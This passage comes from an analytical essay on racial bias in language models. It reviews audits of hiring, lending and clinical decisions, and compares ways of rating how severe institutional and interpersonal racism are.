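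Salary estimates don't settle the disagreement. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 29,808 versions of 2,484 résumés. The models consistently estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men than for women, but differences by race varied from model to model. The racial comparison is also hard to interpret because each group's résumés listed different affiliations, some of which might seem relevant to the job, and because four models, when asked, recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time.

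With simple prompts, a name alone seems to make little difference to current leading models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the same may not be true of a particular employer's product, which could be biased for or against Black applicants. A screen that favours Black applicants because of their race also treats people unequally, although it doesn't add to the disadvantage that Ture and Hamilton described.

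### Lending and the limits of changing a name

Vohra and Ravikiran ran the same tests on lending, using 12 invented credit files under 40 names. Approval rates did not differ significantly by race. The ratings data were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one an earlier study had found in charitable aid. The rankings data were too imprecise to do so, because the test could detect only differences of at least 0.132 places, about twice the size of that effect.

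This test misses much of what makes lending unequal, even if a model scores perfectly. It changes the applicant's name and keeps the credit file the same, but past discrimination can affect what is in the file. If Black applicants have had less access to well-paid jobs and cheap credit, more of them will have thin or damaged credit histories. A model that treats identical files identically will still reject a larger share of Black applicants. Gao and colleagues cite research by Andreas Fuster and others on statistical credit models, which are not language models. In that research, better predictions widened the disparities between racial groups.

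A lender may reply that it has to consider the risk of default. That is a fair answer to the charge that it treats similar people differently, but it doesn't answer the charge that its rules pass on inequality from elsewhere.

### What a doctor's wording does to a model's advice

The results of medical audits also depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (2025), Hanna, Wakene and colleagues had four models write discharge instructions from records of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients. They repeated each request four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all now old.

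Tone, readability and the most common words barely changed with race. One of about 28 comparisons was statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce, and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction. But these measures reveal little about treatment, since two sets of instructions can be equally friendly and easy to read even if only one includes advice to book a follow-up appointment. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences.

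*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) measured treatment directly and varied both the patient's identity and the language of the case notes. The patients had sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Each case had a neutral note and versions that expressed doubt, blamed the patient or used degrading descriptions. In a neutral note, a patient might still have 10/10 pain, while in the doubting version he "is insisting" that his pain is still 10/10. The vital signs and test results stayed the same across versions.

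Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, chose among four treatment options for each patient. The researchers scored the least responsive option 0, the two intermediate options 50 and the most comprehensive 100. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of a strong opioid. All nine models shifted towards less care when the patient's notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Sentences expressing doubt about the patient reduced care the most.

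The patient's stated race, age and gender mattered far less than the wording. The result is still relevant to racism, because doctors may not use such language equally about everyone. Huang and colleagues cite research on racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility, and note that racial bias and unfounded suspicions of drug-seeking contribute to the undertreatment of sickle cell pain.

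Suppose doubting language appears in the notes of 20% of Black patients and 10% of white patients, and that it lowers the chance of strong pain relief from 70% to 50% for patients of either race. Then 66% of Black patients get strong pain relief, compared with 68% of white patients. An auditor who changed only the patient's race would find no bias. The hospital's routine of feeding old notes into the model would still produce unequal treatment, which is institutional racism in Macpherson's sense.

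The results warrant caution because the scoring assumes that more treatment is always better, which isn't true, especially with opioids, and because the researchers invented the notes. They conclude that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases, but they didn't test any doctors on the same cases, so the experiment supports "inherit" but not "exacerbate". Letting the models reason at length reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Having a model first rewrite the notes in neutral language worked less well.

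The results of studies of this kind are also hard to combine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 24 such studies published between 2021 and 2024, and had to summarise their results in words because the studies differed too much to combine statistically.

### Three routes to structural racism

An audit tests one decision at a time, so it can't detect structural racism directly. In a 2024 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ashwini K.P., the Special Rapporteur on racism, rejected the idea that technology is neutral and warned that AI can entrench racial discrimination. Her examples include predictive policing, in which software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, they record more crimes there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. Language models could create similar feedback loops between institutions.

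Researchers have shown that many models share a bias. An and colleagues found the same pattern, favouring women and penalising Black men, in models from different developers. All nine models that Huang and colleagues tested shifted towards less care, and all 19 in Törnberg's test of dialect rated African American English as less professional. An employer who switches to another supplier's model may therefore get the same bias.

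The claim that shared bias shuts the same people out of many jobs is an inference, but a plausible one, because employers rely on common suppliers. Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, but the ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. Employers that share a model may still make different decisions, since each adds its own prompt and job description. A shared bias can also help a group, as the hiring results for Black names show.

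A model may put individual applicants at a disadvantage even without a racial gap. In the test by Gao and colleagues, changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 7% of pairs, almost equally often in each direction. These changes nearly cancel out across the whole group, but an applicant whose name happens to lead to worse answers faces that disadvantage at every firm if they all use the same model.

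**Model output returns as training data.** Developers already train models on text and labels that other models produced. If a model marks writing in African American English as unprofessional, and a company uses those labels to train its next screening tool, the new tool will learn the same judgement. Whether the gap then grows depends on two numbers. Let h be the racial gap in labels made by people, s the share of labels made by the previous model, and a the factor by which a model exaggerates or shrinks the gap it learns from. Then:

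next gap = (1 − s) × h + s × a × current gap

As long as s × a is below 1, the gap settles at (1 − s) × h / (1 − s × a). With a human gap of 10 points, the long-run results are:

| Share of labels from models | Models shrink the gap by a fifth | Models copy it exactly | Models exaggerate it by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 10 | 50 |

If models exactly copy the racial gap in their training labels, the gap stays the same size. Even mild exaggeration becomes serious once models supply most of the labels, because fewer human judgements remain to offset it. If the models' share of the labels multiplied by the factor by which they exaggerate the gap reaches 1, the gap keeps growing until something else stops it.

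Researchers have shown that models can produce biased labels, and that training on a model's output can pass on its tendencies. The claim that bias grows as this cycle repeats is an inference from these findings. The cycle might also push bias in the opposite direction, since post-training seems to have turned an advantage for white names into an advantage for Black ones.

Records of past decisions can create a similar loop. A firm that trains its next screening model on the careers of people it hired has no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If the old screen wrongly rejected good Black applicants, the records contain no evidence of the mistake.

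**Some groups get worse service.** There is strong evidence that training corpora contain very little text in many languages, that filters remove African American English disproportionately, and that models do worse on reasoning tests written in several dialects. If schools, clinics and government offices all adopt such models, people who speak those languages or dialects would face the same poor performance at each one.

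Small differences in accuracy can add up. In an invented example, a benefits office's chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Haitian Creole, and an applicant needs four correct answers to complete a claim. If the errors are independent, 66% of English speakers get all four, but only 32% of Haitian Creole speakers do. Any effect on incomes, health or schooling is an inference from these rates, and a fair comparison would have to include the help Haitian Creole speakers had before. If the office previously offered them none in their language, the chatbot might reduce the inequality, as long as its mistakes don't cause people to lose their claims.

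### How much of the inequality a model causes

Suppose 3% of a firm's white applicants get jobs, but only 1.62% of its Black applicants do. To find out how much of this the model causes, the firm has to separate the stages of hiring:

| Stage | White applicants | Black applicants | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the required experience | 30% | 20% | 66% |
| Pass the model's screen, if they have it | 50% | 45% | 17% |
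| Get an offer from the interviewers, if they pass | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Hired overall | 3% | 1.62% | 100% |

In this example, the model accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Two-thirds comes from differences in experience, which earlier employers may have unfairly denied to Black applicants. These shares come from the logarithms of the ratios between the two groups, because the stages multiply together.

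The model replaced human screeners, who may also have discriminated. If they passed 50% of the qualified white applicants and only 40% of the qualified Black ones, 1.44% of Black applicants were hired before the change. In that case, the model still discriminates, but it has made the outcome less unequal. Whether the firm should keep it depends on both this comparison and whether a better screen is available.

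Human hiring is a low standard to compare models against. Keita and colleagues report that more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. In the best-known American experiment, published in 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. In a later experiment, researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 when they compared similar jobs at the same employer.

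GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is close to the human one, but equal gaps in percentage points can reflect different relative disadvantages. The model approved 91% of applicants, rejecting about 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back roughly 10% of applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names. A Black name therefore reduced an applicant's chance of a callback by about a third, whereas with GPT-3.5 it reduced the chance of approval by only about 2%.

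Bias also appears after the interview. *Increasing the ethnic diversity of senior leadership* reports that 5% of candidate assessments in senior recruitment at the English National Health Service were negative, and that women from Black and minority ethnic groups were 1.6 times as likely as white candidates to receive one. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference reflected candidates' performance.

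On these figures, replacing human screeners with a current model might well reduce discrimination against Black applicants. But the two kinds of evidence aren't fully comparable, because the field experiments measured real employers' decisions, while most model audits use short prompts that no company has adopted. Human screeners also differ from one another, so an applicant whom one treats unfairly may be treated better by the next. If many employers use the same model, the applicant faces the same bias at each of them, although the developer can correct the model for all of them at once.

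A biased model can influence a decision even when a person makes the final choice, as companies often promise. In an experiment reported by the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without suggestions, their choices showed little racial bias. When the system was biased, their choices mirrored its bias. Even with moderately biased systems, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, Kitahara and Yamaguchi report. If interviewers can see the model's scores, some of the interview-stage gap in the table above may therefore come from the model.

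Fixing the model would leave most of the gap in that example. If the screen passed 50% of both groups and nothing else changed, 1.8% of Black applicants would get jobs, compared with 3% of white applicants.

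## How the form of racism bears on severity

A company may find that its chatbot occasionally abuses users because of their race and that its hiring software gives Black applicants slightly lower scores. If it can't fix both at once, it has to decide which is worse. Several published scales could help, but they measure different things.

### Severity categories from safety engineering

Khlaaf grades severity in four categories, which build on a US military safety standard. Leaving out damage to property and the environment, they are:

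| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm" |
| Critical | Incitement, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors affecting many people |
| Major | Injuries or consequential errors affecting a few people |
| Minor | Injuries or errors with no long-term effects |

In an informal example, Khlaaf considers a model whose biased text disproportionately harms or benefits different groups, and rates the severity as Critical and the likelihood as "Occasional", which means either a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 or something that will happen several times. These ratings illustrate the method and aren't measurements. The two definitions of "Occasional" can conflict. If a chatbot produces racist abuse in one of every million replies, the probability per reply is one-thousandth of the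 bottom of that range, but a service that sends 100 million replies a day will produce it 100 times a day.

The categories come from *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, a 2022 assessment by Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. They rated biased completions Critical in severity and Probable in likelihood. Under their risk matrix, that combination is unacceptable, and a company must stop operations and fix the problem. They expected controls such as blocking some completions to lower the likelihood to Occasional, which would make the risk "undesirable" and leave senior managers to accept or reject it. They kept the severity at Critical because blocking some completions doesn't make the rest less harmful.

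On this scale, the form of racism affects severity only through its consequences. A racist rejection sent to one applicant would probably be Major, and the same rejection sent to thousands would be Critical. A passing slight would usually be Minor. Incitement that led to a killing would be Catastrophic, even if only one person died.

Khlaaf and colleagues' harm categories overlap. They classify abusive content that makes someone suffer as "direct harm", which they rate Catastrophic, and racist content as "discriminatory harm", which they rate Critical. A racist insult fits both. Discriminatory harm also covers software that invisibly discriminates against loan or job applicants, so a company can't tell from the label alone whether its chatbot or its hiring software is worse.

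### Scale, scope and remediability

Human-rights assessors judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", the criteria in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as quoted in Shift's *Pillar 2*. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) defines scale as how serious the harm is for the victim and scope as the number of people affected. Remediability is how far a remedy can restore victims to their position before the harm. A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irremediable if it delayed.

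For generative AI, BSR, a non-profit consultancy, finds scope easier to estimate than the other two. Usage figures give a rough number of people who could be affected, while the seriousness of a harm varies widely with context. A company may be tempted to give scope the most weight because it is easier to measure.

A training exercise from the National Academies divides each criterion into three levels. Scope is "small" if a harm affects a minority of the relevant population, "medium" if it affects over half, and "large" if it affects a significant share or all of it. The scope rating therefore depends heavily on which population the assessor considers relevant.

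### Scales that grade text or conduct

Most scales that companies build into products are narrower. Microsoft, for example, offers a filter that grades hateful text as safe, low, medium or high. Stereotypes are low, descriptions of a group as inferior are medium, and calls for violence and claims of superiority that justify exclusion are high. By these definitions, the bank's sentence about not placing people of the applicant's race in positions of trust would be medium or high. If the bank's software instead ranked every Black applicant a little lower, the filter would not detect it, because it grades only text.

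The industry consortium MLCommons takes a different approach in its safety benchmark for chatbots. Version 1.0, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, and an automatic evaluator checks whether each answer breaks the rules. An answer breaks the rule on hate if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. A condescending remark and a demand for ethnic cleansing can each count as one violation, although the second might also break the rule on violent crimes. The chatbot's final grade, from Poor to Excellent, reflects how well it resists such prompts, not how bad its worst answers are.

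The 12 hazards don't include racial discrimination in decisions, and bias is listed only as a possible addition. Ghosh and colleagues state that they didn't develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm, that it leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated interactions, and that single prompts can't detect harms that appear only across many outputs. A chatbot could therefore earn the top grade even if it repeatedly slights the same users.

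Smoothwall, whose software monitors pupils' computer use for schools, has a scale specifically for racism:

| Level | What the user has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual incivility or an unintentional microaggression |
| 2 | A subtle insult disguised as a joke, or a stereotype or coded phrase that demeans someone |
| 3 | A known slur or open stereotype, with clear intent to offend |
| 4 | Seriously abusive comments meant to cause severe distress, without physical threats |
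| 5 | Extreme hateful statements, with behaviour escalating towards inciting harm |

This scale is a sensible way for a teacher to decide which pupil to speak to first. But it covers only what one person does to another, and its middle levels depend on intent, which a model may not have. If the school's essay-marking software gave lower marks to work in African American English, the bias wouldn't fit any level, even if it affected every pupil who wrote in the dialect.

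### The argument for ranking institutional racism higher

A company might want to skip all this and rank the forms themselves. The argument would go like this. A harm is more severe if it affects more people for longer. An insult hurts one person, perhaps for a day. An organisation's rules affect everyone they apply to for as long as they last, and structural racism affects a whole group for generations. Institutional and structural racism are therefore more severe than the interpersonal kind. (Jones's claim that institutional racism is the most fundamental level doesn't establish this, because it concerns what keeps racial inequality going and not how badly a particular act hurts people.)

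The argument works better for people than for language models. A chatbot that makes condescending remarks can reach millions of people, far more than a person who makes them or a biased hiring screen at a firm that gets fifty applications a year. So the form of a model's output doesn't reliably indicate how many people it affects.

Duration is no more reliable. A firm may correct a biased rule within a week, but an interpersonal act can do permanent harm, most obviously when it incites killing. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill Tutsi and named people to attack. Scholars disagree about how many deaths the broadcasts caused, and the killers also had the support of the army and organised militias. The case shows why no assessor should treat racist speech as minor just because it consists of words from one party to another, although it doesn't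 show that a chatbot's reply would have a similar effect.

The severity of microaggressions may also depend on repetition. Derczynski and colleagues point out that some outputs do harm only when people encounter them more than once. Scope doesn't capture this, because it measures how many people are harmed and not how often each of them is. A million slights could reach a million people once each or 1,000 people 1,000 times each. If every slight does the same amount of harm, the totals are equal. If each one hurts more than the last, the second pattern does more harm, and if people get used to them, it does less.

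The evidence that harm from slights accumulates in this way is suggestive but indirect, because the experiments on pervasive discrimination described earlier didn't expose anyone to repeated slights. So it would be premature to estimate the total harm by multiplying the harm of one slight by the number of slights, or to dismiss slights because each one is small.

Structural racism, by contrast, does enormous harm in total, but a model's share of it is hard to establish. In the earlier invented hiring figures, the model accounted for about a sixth of the gap between Black and white applicants, and it may still have been fairer than the people it replaced. An assessor who attributed the entire gap to the model would have to give every hiring model, good or bad, the same terrible rating.

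BSR's approach helps a little here. It distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and only being linked to it through products or business relationships. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should provide a remedy to the people affected. An employer whose screen wrongly rejects Black applicants causes those rejections and contributes to wider inequality in employment. However, an assessor can't use these degrees of responsibility to determine what fraction of the inequality to attribute to the model.

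If two harms are equally serious for each person, the one that affects more people for longer is worse. This is the only part of the argument that holds, and it applies to every form of racism. It gives a company reason to look hard for institutional effects, which are easy to miss, but not to rate them as more severe before it has looked.

### Two cases compared

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. A chatbot racially abuses the user in one of every million replies. At 100 million replies a day, that is 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year. A hiring screen used by several large employers lowers the chance of being shortlisted by three percentage points for 200,000 Black applicants a year, so about 6,000 of them lose a place on a shortlist.

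| Criterion | Abusive chatbot | Biased screen |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 36,500 people a year, if nobody is abused twice | 6,000 people lose a place; all 200,000 face worse odds |
| Scale | Distress, usually brief but sometimes lasting | A lost chance of a job, which can reduce income for years |
| Remediability | The company can apologise, but can't undo the experience | Employers can reconsider applicants, if they find the bias in time |

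On the National Academies' levels, the chatbot's scope is small. If it has 50 million users, the abuse reaches fewer than one in a thousand of them each year. The screen's scope depends on how the harm is defined. It is small if the harm is losing a place, which affects 3% of the Black applicants, but large if the harm is being judged unfairly because of race, which affects all of them.

The screen is probably worse in scale, because a lost job can have lasting effects and most people recover from an insult. Either harm could be harder to remedy. The employers could correct the screen, rerun the applications and interview the people it wrongly rejected. But they would first have to discover the bias, and by then somebody else may have the job. A user who receives abuse knows at once and can complain, but will still remember it.

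To rank the two cases overall, an assessor has to decide how many abusive replies are as bad as one lost place on a shortlist. Over a full year, the comparison is 36,500 abusive replies against 6,000 lost places, so the screen is worse if a lost place is as bad as more than about six abusive replies, and the chatbot is worse if it is as bad as fewer. If all the hiring takes place in one month and the screen is then switched off, the comparison for that month is 3,000 abusive replies against 6,000 lost places, and the break-even point falls to one half.

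Adding harms together in this way is a choice. Suppose one in 100,000 abusive replies led a user to suicide, which would mean about one death every three years. An assessor who gives priority to the worst harm to any individual would then rank the chatbot first, however many people the screen affected, while an assessor who adds up all the harm might not.

Nobody benefits from the abusive replies, but when the screen rejects a Black applicant, another applicant takes the place, so the total number of people shortlisted may not change. The screen is still objectionable because it distributes places unfairly, by race, and at the expense of a group that already has worse prospects. An assessor who looked only at the total would miss this. Khlaaf and colleagues describe the distribution of harm as "a critical consideration" for biased output, alongside its severity and probability, but their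 categories don't specify how much weight to give it.

Fixing one problem may not excuse leaving the other. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a principle from traditional risk management that lets a company accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They note that the principle is hard to apply because risks as different as economic loss and discrimination may have no common measure. BSR rejects a related argument, that a product's benefits can justify refusing to address its harms, and holds that no human right ranks above another. On that view, a company would compare the two problems only to decide which to fix first.

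### Who should do the rating

The ranking depends partly on value judgements, so it matters who makes them. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. BSR adds the people whose rights are at stake, or independent experts and civil-society groups if the company can't reach them directly.

Raters disagree, at least about harmful text in general. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of graduate students compared answers from three small models to 984 prompts likely to produce harmful text. Each pair agreed on which answers were harmful and ranked them. Two of the researchers then ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts, and three larger models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked all of them. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where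 1 means identical rankings.

| Raters compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Students and researchers | 0.66 |
| Students and the larger models | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Researchers and the larger models | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| The larger models with one another | 0.70 to 0.79 |

The first and third rows cover only the 85 prompts. These scores are better for comparing pairs of raters than for judging how good the agreement is, because with only three answers to rank, even random rankings overlap a good deal. The larger models agreed more with one another than with people, although three different companies built them. A developer who replaced one automated rater with three might therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy. The students also judged more answers harmful than the models did. They counted 61% of one small model's answers as harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closest of the three larger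 models, counted 56%.

All three models used as raters are now old, and newer ones may agree with people more closely. The criteria also mixed discrimination with violence, self-harm and leaks of personal information. Atil and colleagues didn't report ratings by the students' race, so the study can't show whether Black and white raters would rate racist text differently. The closest evidence on racism comes from Deas and colleagues, who found that three native speakers of African American English hardly ever agreed on which texts reinforced stereotypes, so members of the same group can evidently judge such texts differently.

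When raters do differ, an average can hide the most useful information. If 88 of 100 raters give a remark 1 out of 5 and the 12 who belong to the group it describes give it 4, the average is 1.36. The company would conclude that the remark is nearly harmless, although all 12 raters from the targeted group consider it serious. Publishing the two groups' ratings separately would avoid this.

The people affected know best how much an insult hurts or how losing a job affected them, so their ratings should carry the most weight on scale. But an auditor with the records can see how many applicants the same screen rejected, which a single rejected applicant can't. The employer and its lawyers know which remedies are possible, but they have an interest in calling a harm easy to repair, so someone independent should check what they say.

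### What the form adds to a toxicity score

A single toxicity score leaves out most of what these raters would need. The scores in the next table are invented but typical of such classifiers.

| Output | Toxicity score | Form | What the assessor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur in a reply to a user | 0.95 | Interpersonal | How it affected the user, and whether it encouraged violence |
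| "Surprisingly articulate" in a reference letter | 0.03 | Microaggression | How often the same person encounters such remarks |
| Stories whose struggling student is usually called Maria | 0.02 | Contributes to internalised racism | Whether readers come to believe it about themselves |
| A lower ranking for Black applicants | None | Institutional | How many lose a place, and whether they can challenge it |
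| The same ranking at most employers in a trade | None | Structural | What other options applicants have, and how much the model adds |

An assessor can use the form to decide what evidence to collect and to include the last two outputs, which a classifier can't score at all. The form doesn't determine how severe any of these outputs is. The answers may still be too uncertain to reduce to one number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are, and that discrimination is hard to estimate clearly. An entry such as "between 2,000 and 10,000 applicants, mostly unaware of it" is more informative than a severity score of 3.7.

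Recording the form creates a risk of double counting, because one output can take several forms. Derczynski and colleagues advise assessors to name every category that captures an essential aspect of a risk. This is good advice for describing the risk, but an assessor who then adds up the categories may count the same remark twice, because some categories include others. Microaggressions, for example, are a kind of interpersonal racism.

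Suppose a university's software writes "surprisingly articulate" in 300 students' reference letters. Of these students, 200 read the phrase and feel insulted, and 30 lose an interview because of it, including 20 who felt insulted. An assessor who adds 300 cases of interpersonal racism, 200 microaggressions and 30 cases of institutional racism gets 530 cases from 300 letters, although the phrase harmed 210 students.

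The assessor can avoid this by counting people and the harms each suffered, and recording the forms of racism as labels. The 20 students who were insulted and also lost an interview should have two entries, one for each harm. The other 190 should have one each, however many labels the letter carries. The remaining 90 students, who neither saw the phrase nor lost anything because of it, should still be included in the estimate of how often the software produces the phrase.
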